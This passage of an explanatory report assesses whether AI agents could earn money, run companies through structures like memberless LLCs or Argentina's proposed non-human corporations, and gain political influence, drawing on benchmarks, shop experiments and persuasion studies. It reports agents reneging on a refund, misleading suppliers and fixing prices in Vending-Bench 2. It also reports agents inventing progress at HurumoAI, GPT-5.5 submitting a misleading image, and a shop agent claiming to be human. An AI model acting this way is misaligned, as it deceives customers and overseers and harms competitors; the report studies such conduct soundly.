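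For example, suppose a share worth $100.10 is selling for $100, and every 1,000 shares that a trader buys push the price up by one cent. After 10,000 shares the price reaches $100.10, and the trader has made about $500. A trader with a thousand times as much money would still make only $500. A million copies of the trader would have to share that $500, and if they all bought at the same moment they might push the price above $100.10 and lose money.

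A 66% annual return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion, so a trader can become very rich even if individual opportunities are limited. A human-level agent would first have to find patterns that well-funded firms had missed. It could keep a discovery secret, but copies of the same model working for other principals might well find the same pattern.

The third case is a market where one seller gets most of the income. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. For audiences, several mediocre performances don't replace one excellent one, and a recording lets the best performer serve millions of people at little extra cost. An agent can also serve a huge audience cheaply by writing software. But an agent competing with its own copies can't be better than they are, so the superstar's income would more likely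 go to the owner of a slightly better model, or of a product that people already use because their friends do.

Competition to become the winner also reduces profits. Suppose a million equally good agents each build an app, and the app that becomes the standard earns $1 billion. Average earnings are $1,000 per app. If each app costs $1,000 in computing to build, the agents' owners break even as a group. One of them still makes a fortune, which is why the argument from exceptional individuals is strongest in markets like this.

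Inventors tend to keep little of what their inventions are worth. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), compared productivity growth with profits in American business from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of the benefit of lower costs, profits would have risen with productivity. He estimated that they kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, and most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Their share started at about 7% and then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up.

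If this held for agents, inventions worth $1 trillion to society would bring their innovators about $22 billion in extra profit. The estimate is an average across the economy, so some innovators did far better, and it excludes the ordinary return on the money they invested. It also comes from a period when humans had to imitate each invention. Agents could probably do this faster, so innovators would lose their advantage sooner.

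### Whether starting capital will matter more

Some writers expect AI to make starting capital more important and rags-to-riches careers rarer. They argue that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Investors struggle to recognise exceptional people, few are available to hire, and many would rather work on their own ideas. Samuel Langley had government money for his flying machine, but the Wright brothers, who made bicycles in Ohio, beat him using their own savings. Once anyone can rent copies of a first-rate AI engineer, investors no longer have to find such a person and persuade them to join. A venture fund could start hundreds of companies without any human founders.

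Someone with only their own skills would then be trying to sell what a billionaire could rent for perhaps $10 an hour.

An agent that starts with nothing is in the same position, because it has only its labour to sell and copying makes that labour cheap. Cheap labour also weakens Karnofsky's idea that agents could multiply by spending their earnings on more hardware. The example of monthly doubling assumed that each agent earned twice its running cost. If agents earned only 5% more than their running cost, doubling would take more than 14 months, and at zero profit the population would stop growing.

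The claim about capital may be overstated. Cheap expert labour also makes it cheaper to start a company, so a founder may need less money. Rich investors could all rent the same agents and would compete away each other's profits, just as the agents do. Owning something scarce, such as chips or land, would be a more reliable advantage than having cash for labour. Nakamoto's fortune came from an idea that nobody else had managed to make work, and some ideas like that may remain. An agent with one might also borrow money, as Hanson's uploads do, but only from a lender who could enforce the debt.

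### Tests of what agents can earn

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, proposed a direct test in 2023. Someone gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI has to find a product, arrange for a factory to make it, and market and sell it, with human help only for a few formal steps. No developer appears to have claimed that its AI has passed. Mollick set a smaller version of the test when he asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that makes $20,000 in a year. The result is not yet known.

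A single pass would be weak evidence of business skill, because someone who gambled $100,000 at fair odds until they had either $1 million or nothing would succeed one time in ten. Twenty AIs with no business sense could therefore produce two passes if they took enough risk. To make the test convincing, testers would need to run it many times and publish every result. The test also provides the starting capital, so it can't show what an agent could do without any.

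*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents can do work that clients have already paid people for. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Professionals charged $143,991 in total for them, a little over $20 for each hour they worked. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

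The best agent in 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The projects it completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it tended to succeed on cheaper ones. Many failures across the agents tested were basic, such as empty files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. With so few projects, Fable 5's true rate could be between about 11% and 20%. The newer agents also had better conditions, including up to 24 hours for each project and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, lists the same three scores at the top.

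An agent selling its own services would also need to know when its work is good enough to deliver. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the projects and found that it would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Clients who discovered this would probably check all the agent's later work and so be willing to pay less for it.

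The Remote Labor Index leaves out much of what freelancers do to earn a living, such as finding clients, negotiating, working in a team and waiting months to see whether something worked. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests like this wouldn't show that agents could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

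The index also has two ways of putting a monetary value on success, which differ in who gets the surplus. One counts what the agent would earn if it charged the professional's price. The other counts what clients would save if they paid only the agent's running cost. Hanson's argument implies that the second is closer to what would happen once many agents could do the work.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of office work, with more than a thousand tasks across 55 fields, designed with help from over 250 industry experts. The original paper reports that agents fully completed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. The much higher scores on Snorkel AI's list come from 122 public tasks, so comparing the two results doesn't show progress over time. This test has no customers or prices either. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that agent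 benchmarks in general focus on different kinds of work from those that account for most jobs and economic value.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and operating costs together, but the Remote Labor Index allows a rough calculation. Its median project paid $200 and the average about $600. At a 15.8% success rate, Fable 5 would earn between $32 and $95 per attempt if it got those prices for accepted work and nothing for the rest. The Center for AI Safety allowed it to spend up to $150 on each project, so it would lose money if it used the whole budget every time.

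Most projects finished below that limit, and computing keeps getting cheaper. An agent could also take only work it does well, which for the 2025 agents included sound effects, logos and written reports. That might make it profitable for a while, but every other copy of it would have the same strengths and could bid for the same jobs.

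## Whether an AI agent can found and run a company

An agent could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index and still own nothing, because the client would pay whoever signed the contract, and software can't sign for itself. The law treats a program as property and attributes any order it places to the person or firm using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract without any human reviewing it, but the contract binds the people or firms that deployed them.

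A company would solve this problem for an agent because a company is a legal person. It can own assets, sign contracts, hire people, sue, and outlive any particular manager or copy of a model. It usually has limited liability, so if it fails, creditors can take the company's assets but not its owners' personal property.

How much a company helps an agent depends on who can overrule the agent. Suppose an agent manages a freelancer's company and earns $50,000 translating manuals. The money belongs to the company, and the agent can spend it on staff or computing until the freelancer replaces the agent or closes the company. The agent would have the final say, short of a court order, only if the company had neither an owner nor a human manager. Some organisations already have no owners, such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. But the foundation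 has a board of people with legal duties, so an agent would have to take the board's place too.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law may already allow this. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a business whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost as they like through a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's argument has four steps:

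1. A person founds an LLC as its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any other assets to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

The program would control a legal person rather than become one, but for holding money the two are nearly equivalent.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. Under the model LLC act that many states have copied, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it isn't on the act's list of rules that an agreement can't change. For states that require a member, he suggests setting up two such companies that own each other.

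Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He argued that software could control most types of company in most countries, and that no single government could stop this, because companies can move to another jurisdiction and jurisdictions compete for their registration fees. He expected such companies to prosper first in crime, where having no human to arrest helps most.

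Other lawyers doubt that a court would accept any of this. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), argues that Bayern's reading stretches the statutes well beyond what their drafters intended. The 90-day rule looks like a grace period for finding a new member, for instance after the only one dies. The model act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the company's members, and it's unclear how such an agreement could govern a company with no members.

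No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software. In patent law, a neighbouring area, a US federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an AI system can't be an inventor, because the patent statute reserves that status for individuals, meaning human beings. Company statutes use the broader word "person", which includes other companies, so the patent ruling doesn't settle the matter. The law is clearer for corporations, because Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person.

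Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, the company he describes would face practical difficulties. American banks have to identify a real person who controls a company when the company first opens an account. A court that disliked the arrangement could appoint a receiver to take over the assets, and perhaps nobody with standing would object.

Wyoming has gone furthest in allowing for software in company law. Its 2021 statute covers decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, the type of shared ledger that Bitcoin uses. A DAO can register as an LLC and choose to be managed by its members or by an algorithm. If it chooses an algorithm, someone must be able to update the programs, and the organisation dissolves if it approves no proposal and takes no action for a year. Wyoming's legislators had in mind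 programs that follow fixed rules, such as paying out money after a vote, rather than agents that exercise judgment. In 2024 the state added a non-profit form for DAOs that requires at least 100 members.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 moved in the opposite direction, passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and features of the natural environment. These laws don't address Bayern's method, which doesn't require the program to be a legal person because the LLC already is one. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses the method more directly, because it would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

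### Argentina's non-human corporation

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill more ambitious than Wyoming's law. It would replace the whole companies law, which dates from 1972. Existing Argentine law already left some room for automation. Partners in a simplified joint-stock company can largely design its organisation themselves, and Vanney (2024) examined whether software could replace people in its corporate roles.

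Milei explained the idea in a Financial Times article on 4 June, to which his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he promised to leave AI itself unregulated, to tax companies lightly and to create a category called the non-human corporation. AI agents or robots would run these corporations, which could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. They would have limited liability and would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners. This last requirement is odd, because most countries' rules define a beneficial owner as a human being, and a corporation without human shareholders might have none to disclose.

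Milei argued that AI systems that use their own judgment in unpredictable surroundings cannot exist without limited liability. He compared the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for such a partnership's debts, so anyone who held the DAO's tokens might have had to pay for its mistakes.

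The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. He warned that legal personhood would give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems. He also warned that AI corporations could become experts in legal loopholes and would be hard to deter from crime, because the threat of prison, the strongest deterrent for human executives, would not work on them. He then used Milei's own comparison against him. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) recounts his point that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built the city of Batavia there, and ruled the region from it as a private empire. Suleyman agreed with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

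Milei published a long answer later that month, described in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. He pointed out that nobody can jail an ordinary corporation either, and that courts punish corporations by fining them, seizing their assets or dissolving them. He said that people exploit loopholes too, and no country has abolished companies because of it. He also argued that autonomous AI businesses might appear whatever the law says, and that registering them as companies gives the authorities something to monitor and close. He added that AI managers might be more cautious than human ones because they could calculate consequences precisely, and cited the robots in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* as an example, though most of those stories are about robots whose rules produce behaviour that nobody expected.

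Milei makes a good point about registration. An agent with money in a registered company is richer than an agent with none, but a court can freeze that money with one order. His answer on deterrence is weaker, because a fine only deters a company that can pay it. Suppose an illegal scheme would bring in $200,000, with a 50% chance that the authorities catch the company, take back the $200,000 and fine it another $1 million. A company with $5 million in assets would lose $400,000 on average and should stay away. A company with $50,000 can't lose more than $50,000, so on average it would gain $75,000. Human managers of a poor company also have to fear prison. The law would need some substitute for prison when the managers are AIs, such as compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

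Milei also made his argument conditional on the agent valuing "its own survival, continuity, or resources". Dissolving a company takes away its bank account and contracts, but the model that managed it keeps running for other customers. An agent might still protect the company because it needs the company's money to reach its goal. How strongly that need would restrain the agent depends on the goal and on whether someone would give another copy of the agent a new company.

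Mauricio París objects on principle to granting full legal personality to entities that lack consciousness, morality and the capacity to suffer. In an article excerpted in ECIJA's *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), he calls this a surrender of the law to technology. Ordinary companies lack all of these too, but they have people acting for them. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* bases its objection on this difference, arguing that company law gives a business its own assets and limited liability but has never accepted that nobody is responsible for what it does.

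### What the bill requires, and what became of it

According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, the bill would let a company conduct its business through AI agents, with no employees, if it put the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a type of company modelled on the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Neither arrangement would make an AI agent a legal person, because the company would hold the rights, debts and property.

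| Matter | Milei's article | The bill of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | AI agents or robots | An automated company needs no staff. A DAO company needs human administrators and a human legal representative |
| Owners | Human shareholders optional | Only members whom the DAO company has identified beforehand can hold its tokens |
| Debts | Limited liability | The company's assets answer for its debts, but a human promoter answers without limit during formation |
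| Oversight | AI itself unregulated, beneficial owners disclosed | A human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply |

The promoter is the person who signs the founding document and sets the company up. The promoter's unlimited liability covers only the period of formation, and once the company is properly registered, the promoter is no longer liable to outsiders for debts from that period. Requiring a human promoter therefore does little more than put a human name on the founding document. The human administrators matter more, because they remain liable for fraud, abuse of their powers and breaches of the law.

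The automated company may be the more radical of the two. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the original text as allowing a board made up of AI agents. Other legal commentators say that a director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what it does. If both readings are right, there would be someone to sue only when the company had a human director.

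Pablo Serdán, a lawyer, told the Buenos Aires Herald that this departs from current practice, in which AI agents already trade and move funds by themselves, but always within a company that has human owners.

The bill reached the Senate on 1 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that Sturzenegger defended it there on 24 June, telling senators they had no reason to think automated companies would be less safe than others. The bill then stalled, and *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that the ruling bloc revived it on 11 August. That month the bloc's leader, Patricia Bullrich, said she wanted to amend it so that every automated company had accountable humans, and *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reports that the government agreed to change that part of the text.

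Río Negro's *La alerta global por la IA llegó al Congreso* reports that by September public alarm about advanced AI had spread to the Senate and that, despite the concession, legislators from several blocs, including allies of the government, were privately refusing to support autonomous companies. They were more willing to pass the rest of the reform and suggested that the government withdraw or rewrite the section on automation. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies, and its title refers to human responsibility.

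In October Sturzenegger described a much more modest plan. La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans would supervise the companies, which would operate autonomously, and that Congress had reached a consensus on this. Human supervision would make the non-human corporation close to an ordinary company with very few staff. Any such consensus hasn't produced a law. Congress is meeting in an extraordinary session from 1 to 31 December 2026, when it can consider only matters the president has put on the agenda. La Brújula 24's *El Gobierno oficializó las sesiones extraordinarias* (2026) and El Día Online's *Sesiones extraordinarias en diciembre* both list the 11 items, and the companies bill isn't among them. Unless Milei adds it, the non-human corporation will still be a proposal at the end of the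 year.

### Agents in charge of a shop

The best evidence on whether agents could run a company comes from tests with vending machines. Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench* in early 2025. In this simulation, an agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and has to find suppliers by email, order stock and set prices. The benchmark tests whether the agent can keep doing these simple tasks for months of simulated time.

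Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, finished its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock. The one person who tried the simulation, for five hours, finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, often after a small mistake such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one run Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. These failures didn't cluster around the point when the model's memory filled up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

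A harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, appeared in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, but Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn around $63,000.

Opus 4.6 also behaved badly when instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it misled suppliers about what their rivals were charging. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded the other agents to fix prices. Executives go to prison for price-fixing in the United States, so this is a small example of what Harari was worried about. All of this happened in a simulation, and the model may well have realised that.

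Real customers are harder for an AI agent to deal with, especially if they find it amusing. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claudius could search for products, set prices, message customers and pay Andon Labs' staff to restock the fridge. It started with roughly $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

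Claudius lost money mostly because it was too obliging. It gave discount codes to nearly anyone who asked, although nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic and qualified for the staff discount. When an employee asked for a tungsten cube, others did too, and Claudius bought a batch and sold them at a loss. It also missed a profitable sale when someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a day or so around 1 April, it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

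The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Newer Claude models ran the shop, with software for tracking customers and stock, and the business expanded to New York and London. It now rarely had a week in which it lost money on its sales. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to stricter procedures. Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which usually meant a higher price and a longer wait. Claudius was still easy to mislead. It almost signed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids, and an employee nearly convinced it that a staff vote had made one of his colleagues chief executive.

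When the Wall Street Journal installed a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters set out to ruin the business and succeeded. They talked the agent into giving away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5, and it lost hundreds of dollars. A human shopkeeper would have turned them away. Any agent that controls large sums will attract people who try much harder to exploit it than the reporters did.

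In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a startup called HurumoAI with AI agents as its executives and staff. He wrote in *Wired* that the agents made up progress, such as user tests that had never taken place. When he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it, until they had used up the $30 of computing credit he had bought. They eventually helped produce a working product, but Ratliff had to start and stop nearly every piece of work himself.

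In April 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, based on a Claude model, $100,000 to make the shop profitable. Luna chose the stock and decoration, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. In Stockholm an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, began running a café with a little over $21,000. The Associated Press reported a few weeks later that the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, although much of the spending was on one-off opening costs. Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it missed the bakery's ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

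A few weeks is too short a time to judge a café, and many human owners lose money in their first year. These businesses also show that an agent can do a lot without legal standing, since Luna recruited people and Mona dealt with suppliers. But both acted in Andon Labs' name. The company signed the lease, employs the staff and bears the losses, and it can close either business at any time.

### Copying the best managers

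The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that people underestimate AI firms because they picture a single clever agent and overlook the effects of copying. A chief executive such as Google's Sundar Pichai sees a tiny part of what happens in his company and decides most things from summaries. An AI manager could have a copy in every meeting and on every project, each with the same knowledge and priorities, and the copies could pool what they learned. Human companies are also very hard to reproduce, because much of what makes them work is in the habits and relationships of their staff. A successful AI firm could copy its whole workforce, including those habits, and open another branch the next day.

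Better management can make a company more productive. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which consultants taught randomly selected Indian textile plants, for free, routine practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year, a large gain from methods that were already standard elsewhere. Software could presumably spread such methods faster than consultants do. But if every firm could rent the same AI manager, competition would pass most of the gain on to customers, as Hanson's argument about pay implies.

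A reader of Patel's essay objected that it ignores the cost of computing, which would often make firms prefer one agent to many. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of an agent's work at $10 an hour. One agent finishes it in about four days for $1,000. Ten agents could split the work, but if each also spends three hours reading messages from the others, the project takes 13 hours and costs $1,300. The extra $300 is worth paying only if the firm needs the project done sooner.

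Another reader asked whether anybody would have built Tesla if every startup since 2010 had consisted of Steve Jobs clones. A more basic problem is that copies share weaknesses, and Project Vend provides a little evidence of this. In its second phase, Anthropic appointed another Claude agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash, built from the same model, was lenient in much the same way. It approved requests for lenient treatment, such as refunds and store credit, about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

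Other parts of the experiment are more favourable to Patel. A third agent that handled only custom merchandise, such as T-shirts and stress balls, did well, so dividing the work helped even though the agents were so alike. The rule about checking costs before quoting a price also worked wherever Anthropic applied it, and copying such a rule to a thousand shops takes no effort. Fast-food chains similarly grew by writing down procedures that ordinary managers could follow.

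Patel's argument assumes an AI manager worth copying, and none of these trials has produced one. Claudius needed Anthropic's engineers to notice problems, write new procedures and decide which tools to add, which is most of what a good manager does. An agent that could do this without them would make Patel's firm much more plausible. Another of his readers thought that agents that could do everything else in a company would end up running it too, whoever was nominally in charge. The directors of a Delaware corporation would still have to be people, but the law can't stop them from approving whatever the agents recommend.

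## From money and persuasion to political control

An AI agent can't sit in a parliament or command a regiment, so it could gain political power only through people who can. It could spend money on politics, persuade voters, advise officials until they leave decisions to it, or help somebody take power by force. These routes need different resources, so an agent that fails at one might still succeed at another, for example by becoming a trusted adviser when it has no money to spend.

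### Spending

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American politics attracted so little money when government decisions are worth so much to the companies they affect. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder returned to the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2002), using figures from the 2000 election. Candidates and parties raised about $3 billion over two years, while the federal government spent $2 trillion in 2000 alone. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in a year when the government awarded $134 billion in defence contracts.

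Companies donate less than they would if donations reliably bought policy at such high returns. Two fifths of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the fund through which a company's managers can donate jointly, and only 4% of such committees' donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit. Ansolabehere and colleagues think interest groups give little because donations gain them little. In their survey of nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress, about three quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or one in the wrong direction.

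Ansolabehere and colleagues' own analysis suggests that money can look more powerful than it is because groups tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. They examined how often each member of the House of Representatives voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, against more than 30 points for a change of party. When they compared each member with the same member in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

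In the invented example of a million copies in twenty groups, each group had $10 million to spend on politics. That is about three quarters of what the whole defence industry gave in 2000, and this evidence suggests it would have little effect on votes in Congress. It might have more influence where fewer people are watching, such as on the wording of a clause, but a study of recorded votes can't detect that. The evidence also predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which freed American companies to spend without limit on campaigning that they don't coordinate with a candidate. Spending on federal elections reached about $16 billion in 2024, but that was only about 0.05% of national income, compared with 0.04% in 2000.

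Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign shows how little even a huge sum can buy. Bloomberg, a media billionaire and former mayor of New York, entered the race for the Democratic nomination in November 2019 and spent about $1 billion of his own money in a little over three months. On Super Tuesday, when 14 states voted, he won only American Samoa, while Joe Biden, who had far less money, won ten states. Bloomberg withdrew the next morning. He finished with about 2.5 million votes, having spent roughly $400 for each. He had done better in smaller contests, winning three elections for mayor after spending more than $250 million on them. He won the last by under five points, so money may have decided that one.

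Money can also buy access to political leaders. Elon Musk spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Donald Trump, and then led a White House drive to cut federal spending. But he left within months and failed to stop a budget bill he opposed. In April 2025, groups he funded spent about $20 million on a judicial election in Wisconsin, and the candidate they backed lost by ten points.

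Silvio Berlusconi is a better example of wealth leading to national office. He owned Italy's three main private television channels, launched a party in early 1994 using staff from his advertising company, and was prime minister by May. He led the country for about nine years in total. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that his party's 1994 vote share was about one percentage point higher in towns that had received his channels early, when they showed only light entertainment. That effect is far too small to explain the 21% his party won. Corruption investigations had just destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for decades, leaving millions of voters looking for a replacement. Berlusconi could also stand for office himself, whereas an agent would have to back a human candidate who could ignore it after winning.

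Governments can also turn on the rich. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man and was funding opposition parties when armed officers arrested him in October 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and a state oil company acquired most of his business. Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, his payments company, which was about to raise around $35 billion. Ma stayed out of public view for about three months and later gave up control of Ant. Both men were far richer than the evidence suggests an agent could soon become, and both had legal rights that an agent lacks.

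The companies that Milei proposed would let agents spend on politics without a human owner's approval. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa de crear empresas no humanas con IA* reports Harari's warning that these companies could presumably donate to election campaigns, with AI agents deciding where the money goes. He thinks a country that allowed this could become an AI state, in which non-human corporations would in effect govern the people. The American evidence suggests that donations alone wouldn't give them that much power. But one model could manage thousands of companies, so a limit on each company's donations would do little unless companies under common control shared a single limit.

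Lobbying may suit agents better than donating. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbyists as something like free staff for legislators who already share their aims. Lobbyists supply research, draft text and track who supports a bill, all of which an agent could do on a computer. But a lobbyist's free help is worth much less once a legislator can rent an equally good agent for $18 an hour.

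The companies that own the agents might gain more political power by withholding the agents' work than through money or persuasion. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a scenario in which a few AI companies supply so much of the world's intellectual work that they can cut off a whole country, with an effect like that of a general strike. He presents this as an extreme possibility, and it depends on rivals being unable to offer a substitute. The power would belong to the companies' human owners, not the agents. Carvalho thinks the main danger is an elite that controls the AI, rather than an AI that nobody controls.

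### Persuasion

Current models are already more persuasive in writing than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each effect with that of a non-political chat with a model.

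| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the issues, after about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
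| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, practising with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | Instructions only | About 10 |
| AI | Instructions only | About 13 |

In all the groups of human persuaders except the random workers, the best could win up to £1,000, so those groups had good reason to try. AI also won over more of the people who initially opposed the proposal. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

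The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' speed and length. Across all the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims appeared to work about as well as accurate ones. The slowed-down AI did no better than the coached debaters, which is consistent with a human-level agent being faster than people rather than cleverer.

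The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked with an AI and others with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

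Field experiments on real campaigns have found even smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 experiments on American campaigns' visits, calls, letters and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes shifted opinions when they contacted people months in advance, but the effect had usually faded by election day. Campaigns had more success in primaries and referendums, where voters can't simply go by party.

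The two sets of results are compatible. Most voters have heard a lot about the main candidates and already have a party, but few have thought much about a particular policy proposal. The participants in the AI experiments had also agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. Their time therefore cost about £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation, more than a hundred times as much as the AI's side, which would have cost about two cents at GPT-5's 2025 price. Making agents cheaper doesn't make people more willing to listen to them.

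Suppose a campaign's agents nevertheless hold such a conversation with 500,000 people in an electorate of 10 million, and 2% of those people switch from one candidate to the other as a result. These 10,000 switches change the gap between the candidates by 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the electorate. That would decide a very close election if the other side had no agents. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested whether the effects accumulate.

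A politician who wants lasting power needs followers as well as favourable opinions. Followers turn up repeatedly, give their own money, recruit friends and stay loyal when loyalty brings hardship or danger. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a very weak test of this commitment. Loyalty also depends on what people expect other supporters to do, since few will join a banned march if they expect to be alone.

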